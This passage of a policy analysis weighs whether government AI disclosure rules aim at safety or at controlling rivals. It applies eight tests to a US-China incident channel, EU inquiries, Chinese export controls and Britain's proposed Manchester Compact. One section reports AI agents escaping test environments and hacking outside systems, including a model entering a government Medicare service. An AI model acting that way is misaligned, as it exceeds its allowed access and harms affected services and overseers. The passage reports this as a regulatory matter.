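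| | Safety rules left | Control rules left | Chance that a remaining rule is for control |
|---|---|---|---|
| **At the start** | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| **The government refuses the proof** | 100 | 350 | 350 ÷ 450 = 78% |
| **It also exempts itself** | 50 | 280 | 280 ÷ 330 = 85% |

The same calculation is quicker with odds. The odds of a control purpose start at 1 to 1. The refusal multiplies them by 0.7 ÷ 0.2 = 3.5, and the exemption multiplies them by 0.8 ÷ 0.5 = 1.6, which gives 5.6 to 1, or an 85% chance of a control purpose. If the government had accepted the proof and had not exempted itself, that chance would have fallen from 50% to 13%.

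The conclusion depends heavily on the initial estimate. Someone who began by thinking that only 10% of such rules were for control would end at 38% after the same two bad results. An American official and a Chinese official could therefore agree on all the evidence, reason correctly and still disagree about a rule's purpose.

The calculation also assumes that the two results are independent, meaning that among rules with the same purpose, a refusal makes an exemption no more likely. This is often wrong, because a government that greatly fears spies may both distrust new verification equipment and exempt its own laboratories, even if its purpose is safety. Suppose that 75% of the safety-minded governments that refused the proof also exempt themselves, instead of 50%. Then 75 safety rules remain instead of 50, and the exemption raises the chance that the purpose is control only from 78% to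 79%. Treating the two results as independent would therefore count much of the same evidence twice.

Mixed motives are another problem, because the calculation allows only two kinds of rule, safety and control. Suppose that safety, control and mixed rules are equally common at the start, and that governments refuse the proof for 50% of the mixed rules and exempt themselves from 70% of them. If a government does both, the chances are about 55% that its rule is for control, 35% that it is mixed and 10% that it is for safety. The 85% in the first example is the chance that a rule belongs in the control category when safety is the only alternative, not the share of the rule's purpose that is control. Many real rules may belong in neither category.

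Mixed motives are common in arms control. *The Purposes of Arms Control* describes how people with very different aims can support the same agreement, some for its immediate benefits and others for what they expect it to lead to later. The naval treaties that held Japan to a smaller fleet, for example, had more than one purpose, since they also limited fortified bases to favour defence in the Pacific.

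### Which tests discriminate best?

A test discriminates well if passing it costs a safety-minded government very little and costs a control-minded government the thing it wants. Nobody has measured this for AI rules, so the order here is a judgement, from strongest to weakest:

1. **A less revealing proof.** A government that accepts one still gets the safety fact but gives up everything else it might have learned. The test is strong only if the alternative really works.
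2. **Use restrictions.** A government that wants the reports only for safety loses little by promising not to use them for anything else. Anyone can read the law at once, though secret breaches are hard to detect.
3. **What follows a report.** A government would find it hard to fake years of even-handed responses, but the evidence arrives slowly.
4. **Fit between data and hazard.** Outsiders can check the form easily. Bad drafting is common, however, even among governments with good intentions.
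5. **Independence of the recipient.** Few agencies have AI experts, so a government may send reports to the wrong one for lack of a better choice.
6. **Exemptions.** Governments of every kind protect their armies' secrets.
7. **Reciprocity.** A safety-minded government may refuse because it has more secrets to lose, and a control-minded one may agree because it expects to learn more than it reveals.
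8. **Who falls under the threshold.** There are so few frontier developers that almost any sensible threshold affects countries unequally.

The ranking of these tests can change with the facts. An exemption that covered only one government's favourite company would be much stronger evidence of a control purpose than an ordinary military exemption. If the less revealing proof was untested, so that 60% of safety-minded governments would also refuse it, a refusal would raise the chance that the purpose is control only from 50% to 54%.

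### Why do official statements discriminate so poorly?

Almost every government says its disclosure rule is for safety, because saying so is easy and admitting a control purpose would be embarrassing. Suppose 98% of governments with a safety purpose say it, and 95% of those with a control purpose. Hearing it would then lower the probability of a control purpose only from 50% to 49%.

An admission that a rule is meant to hold back a rival is more useful, since a government has little reason to make one falsely. But a single minister may be speaking for one faction or trying to win votes. The panel in the meat case had this difficulty with legislators, because the law reflected some of their views and not others. A statement is much better evidence when the government writes it into the law as a binding limit, because breaking it then has consequences.

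Openness about a measure doesn't settle its purpose either. After Canada seized American fishing boats in 1979, the United States banned Canadian tuna. In 1982 a GATT panel decided that the ban wasn't a disguised restriction, noting that the United States had publicly announced it as a trade measure. Canada objected that an announcement wasn't enough, and it had the better argument, because a government can announce a rule openly and still mislead people about its purpose.

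### Judging effects without knowing motives

Effects are easier to check than motives because they leave records, such as access logs and refused export licences. Motives are spread among hundreds of officials and legislators who may disagree and will eventually leave office. The purpose of an agreement can also change, so a government may keep a rule for different reasons than it adopted it.

Effects can also mislead, because intelligence agencies don't announce what they learn from a report, and a government may have planned a chip restriction long before the report that seemed to cause it. The investigator therefore has to ask what would probably have happened without the report. Documents, leaks and comparisons between similar cases can reduce these ordinary problems of evidence, but documents can't reduce uncertainty about a minister's private intentions.

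Effects are also easier to correct than motives. Brazil could make its tyre ban compliant by closing the loopholes, without admitting to a bad motive. A government whose AI rule looked like a tool of surveillance could delete the questions that no safety official uses and bar its intelligence service from the files, without anyone having to establish what its ministers had wanted.

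## How do current measures fare on these tests?

The eight tests reveal differences between four measures from late 2026 but can't yet settle what the measures are for. The European Commission's questions to Anthropic and OpenAI look most like ordinary safety regulation, while China's draft export controls look most like an effort to decide which foreigners get a technology. The US-China alert channel and Britain's proposed Manchester Compact are harder to judge because their sponsors have published little detail. Neither obliges developers to report anything so far, though both would depend on what developers tell governments.

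### The alert channel between the United States and China

The United States and China first held official talks on AI in Geneva in 2024, and achieved little. According to *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026), the United States sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted.

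On 20 September 2026, at a meeting in Manhattan, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the US and China alert each other to AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that US trade representative Jamieson Greer said the talks excluded export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment. China has consistently wanted to reopen those controls.

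Later that week, after President Xi's visit to Washington, both governments announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which are nearly identical. The White House text calls the technology "super intelligence", a term the Americans said both leaders had agreed to use, but the Chinese text calls it "AI" throughout. The difference is harmless, but it suggests the two governments may struggle to agree on what counts as an incident.

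Officials on both sides played the agreement down. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue must not drift toward global governance (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). When a reporter asked whether China had adopted the narrower American approach, the Chinese foreign ministry's spokesman replied that the UN should remain the main channel for governing AI (Sputnik, 2026, *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制*).

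EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that, as of 17 November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify or what should happen after an alert. Staffing matters because an alert doesn't help if nobody answers it. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defense secretary tried to call his Chinese counterpart, but Beijing declined the call.

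It isn't clear whether the dialogue due in November took place. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry had already called an exchange during the September trade talks the first AI dialogue. According to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said on 10 November that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release.

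Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi asked for closer coordination against AI's security risks. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. But the meeting lasted only about an hour, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026), and also covered trade, Iran and Taiwan, which left little time to work out what an incident report should contain.

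The case for the channel as a safety measure is strong, because an alert could keep one government from mistaking an accident for an attack. But Christopher LaRoche warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the two countries still lack shared criteria for when to send an alert.

The best evidence for the control view comes from Jeannette Chu, who was the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that she said in July that talks give Americans "visibility into where China is going", and that avoiding them would make it harder to understand China's vulnerabilities, let alone exploit them. Chu doesn't speak for the present government, and Chinese officials could also be tempted to use the talks to learn about American weaknesses.

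The exclusion of chip controls fits either reading. If chips were negotiable, China could offer safety promises in exchange for them, a trade that Singer thinks the United States should reject. Each alert might then become part of a negotiation over exports. But leaving chips out also lets the United States keep tightening its restrictions however open China is. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further limited China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. No public evidence connects this to any Chinese disclosure, but a Chinese official might reasonably conclude that candour would gain China nothing.

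Reciprocity is the only test the channel clearly passes, since either government can alert the other on the same terms. That could change if the United States pursues a plan, first reported by Nikkei, to ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats, because the laboratory with more to report would reveal more.

A standard form for alerts would resolve several of the other questions. Under a 1988 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union gave each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches. Each notice gave the planned date, launch area and impact area. This was enough to prevent a false alarm but of little help in copying the missile. An AI form could be just as short. Singer would also keep some things out of the wider talks on testing, such as the prompts each side uses to extract sensitive information from models.

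The governments would still need to say who may read the alerts. If each side promised in writing not to share the alerts with its export control officials, and later published a count of alerts and responses, outsiders could start to judge whether the channel was working as a safety measure.

### The European Commission's questions to Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed that their AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems, including four break-ins by Anthropic's agents. OpenAI said that in June one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics during internal training and evaluation. The company found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes.

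By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*. On 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

The legal dispute is whether the AI Act covers such tests at all. Some lawyers think its research exemption puts the incidents beyond the Commission's reach. But the exemption, in Article 2, doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions". The Commission could argue that a test connected to the open internet took place in the real world, whatever the company intended. A company could answer that the Act's definition describes a planned trial outside a laboratory, and that nobody planned these intrusions. The exemption would also be a weaker defence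 if the model was already on sale when the company tested it.

The Commission's questions fit the danger well. A regulator worried about AI agents escaping needs to know how companies contain them, and has much less need for chip counts or training recipes. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that the Commission asked for either.

The Trump administration has complained since 2025 that European digital rules discriminate against American companies. In December 2025 the US trade representative's office threatened retaliation and named the French AI company Mistral among the European firms it could target. That dispute was about EU digital regulation in general, but the administration could easily make the same complaint about an inquiry into two American laboratories.

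The nationality of the two companies is weak evidence of bias. Both had publicly admitted that their agents had escaped, so a regulator with no interest in nationality would have questioned them too. If Mistral or a Chinese company selling in Europe disclosed a similar escape and the Commission did nothing, that would be stronger evidence. Under the present approach, a company that kept quiet about an escape might never hear from the Commission. Asking every developer of a systemic-risk model the same questions would be fairer, and it would stop the inquiry from penalising companies for being open.

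The AI Act's threshold gives critics somewhat stronger evidence. When European negotiators settled on 10²⁵ FLOP in December 2023, probably only American models exceeded it. France, Germany and Italy had just resisted binding rules for such models, partly to protect young European companies such as Mistral. But the threshold applies to every country's developers, and Mistral has since signed the Code of Practice, so European companies did not get a lasting exemption.

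The tests of recipient and use give mixed results. The AI Office is part of the Commission, which also promotes European AI companies and handles trade policy. Article 78 limits what officials may collect and keep, but it allows some sharing with foreign regulators. The result on reciprocity is also mixed. The EU offers American officials no comparable reports, but it has few frontier laboratories to report on.

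Much of what remains unknown would be in the Commission's files. A formal request under the Act has to state its purpose and specify the information required, so publishing a redacted version would show whether the Commission asked only about containment and testing or also about unrelated secrets. Its decisions over the next few years would show whether it treated European and American companies the same way for the same faults. The Commission could also say whether it would accept less revealing proof, such as an outside evaluator's confirmation that a fault had been fixed.

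### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad, but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology already public through papers or open-source releases would be exempt, and other open-source exports would get simplified licensing. The ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

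The controls are still a draft, but until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The government can therefore learn what Chinese companies plan to export before it has decided what to restrict.

Safety is a sensible reason to treat deployment differently from online access. Once a company delivers a model to a customer's own computers, the customer can remove its safeguards and the company can't take the model back. A company that keeps the model and sells access can watch for abuse and cut the customer off. The exemption for published technology also makes sense, because a licence can't make public information secret again.

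The simpler procedure for open-source exports is harder to explain as a measure against misuse. Users can strip the safeguards out of an open-weight model, so a ministry mainly worried about malicious users would examine these releases most closely. Commercial interests explain the procedure better, because Chinese open models are popular abroad and slow licensing could drive customers away. The ministry might still plan to check such models for dangerous abilities, and the final rules should show whether it does.

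China has used export rules for leverage before. In August 2020, weeks after Trump ordered the sale of TikTok's American business, Beijing added recommendation algorithms to its list of restricted exports. That gave it a say in whether the sale could include the app's most valuable technology. The 2026 draft could let Beijing decide which countries get China's best models, or withhold a technology until a foreign government makes a concession.

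Export controls restrict access by design, so China's draft could deny technology to some foreigners and still have a sincere safety aim. The United States does the same with chips. Its June licensing order to Anthropic was in one respect broader than the Chinese draft, because it covered foreigners who only used the models online. A trade ministry runs the system in both countries, which is some evidence that each aims to control rival states. Such a ministry may be the natural place for export licensing, but it is poorly suited to judging whether a model is dangerous.

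The reciprocity test is hard to apply because Chinese companies report to their own government. The registrations may still reveal a good deal about the companies' foreign customers.

The registration form would be the most useful document for an outsider to see. The misuse explanation becomes much more credible if the form requires the results of tests for cyber or biological dangers, while the control explanation becomes more credible if it requires only details of the technology, the buyer and the destination. Further evidence would have to come from licensing decisions. If the ministry approved an agent for a Russian company but refused the same agent to a similar Japanese company with equally good security, safety would be a poor explanation for the difference. The same comparison would work for American decisions about chips and models.

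### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed an international agreement with four main parts:

- human intervention when AI goes wrong
- disclosure of risks and reporting of incidents
- independent safety checks
- safeguards against misuse

No other government had joined when Burnham announced it. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) reports that Burnham wants to make AI oversight central to Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. The UK's AI Security Institute is due to propose standards before G20 leaders meet in Miami in mid-December.

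The Compact could cover countries left out of the American-Chinese channel, such as Australia, which was affected when an OpenAI model entered its Medicare statistics service. A wider agreement could ensure that the victim's government heard about such an incident wherever it happened. Britain also has reason for concern, as Burnham said AI tools may have played a role in a recent attack, still under investigation, on its Department for Work and Pensions.

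On the control reading, Britain would gain influence and information by supplying the inspectors. Burnham said the institute could help assess developers' models independently. The institute is one of the few public bodies with the expertise to do so, but it also works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ. An American or Chinese laboratory might reasonably ask whether vulnerabilities the institute found would reach GCHQ. Still, Britain would struggle to force a rival to take part, because it dominates neither the chip supply nor the market for AI.

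Britain has not yet written into its own law the rules it wants other countries to accept. Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This order is defensible because a British law passed now might clash with a later G20 agreement. But the government could show good faith by first imposing the reporting duty on developers in Britain, including London-based Google DeepMind.

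The government has been similarly slow to apply cybersecurity rules to itself. Its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would make providers of essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours. The government plans only an amendment to review whether the new rules should cover government services.

The AI Security Institute disclosed its own accident with Claude Mythos 5, but the Compact would be more convincing if it required government testers, as well as companies, to report such incidents. Otherwise it would exempt some of the people who deliberately run the most dangerous experiments.

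The institute's standards may settle some of the tests within days. They could specify which models the Compact would cover, what a developer would have to report, and whether one government could pass a report to another. If they don't specify who would receive the reports, outsiders should look at which agency Britain proposes and whether British intelligence services could read them. American support is doubtful in any case, because the Trump administration has pressed the G20 not to create new oversight bodies.

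### Results

The tests are only as reliable as the records they draw on, and these measures have produced almost none. No government in the four cases appears to have publicly accepted or refused a less revealing proof. In the table, "unknown" can also mean that a measure provides no way to apply the test.

| Test | US–China channel | EU questions | China's draft controls | Manchester Compact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
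| **Fit between data and hazard** | Unknown | Points to safety | Mixed | Points to safety |
| **Reciprocity** | Points to safety | Mixed | Unknown | Mixed |
| **Independence of the recipient** | Unknown | Mixed | Points to control | Mixed |
| **Use restrictions** | Unknown | Mixed | Unknown | Unknown |
| **Exemptions** | Unknown | Mixed | Mixed | Unknown |
| **Who falls under the threshold** | Unknown | Mixed | Unknown | Unknown |
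| **What follows a report** | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| **A less revealing proof** | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
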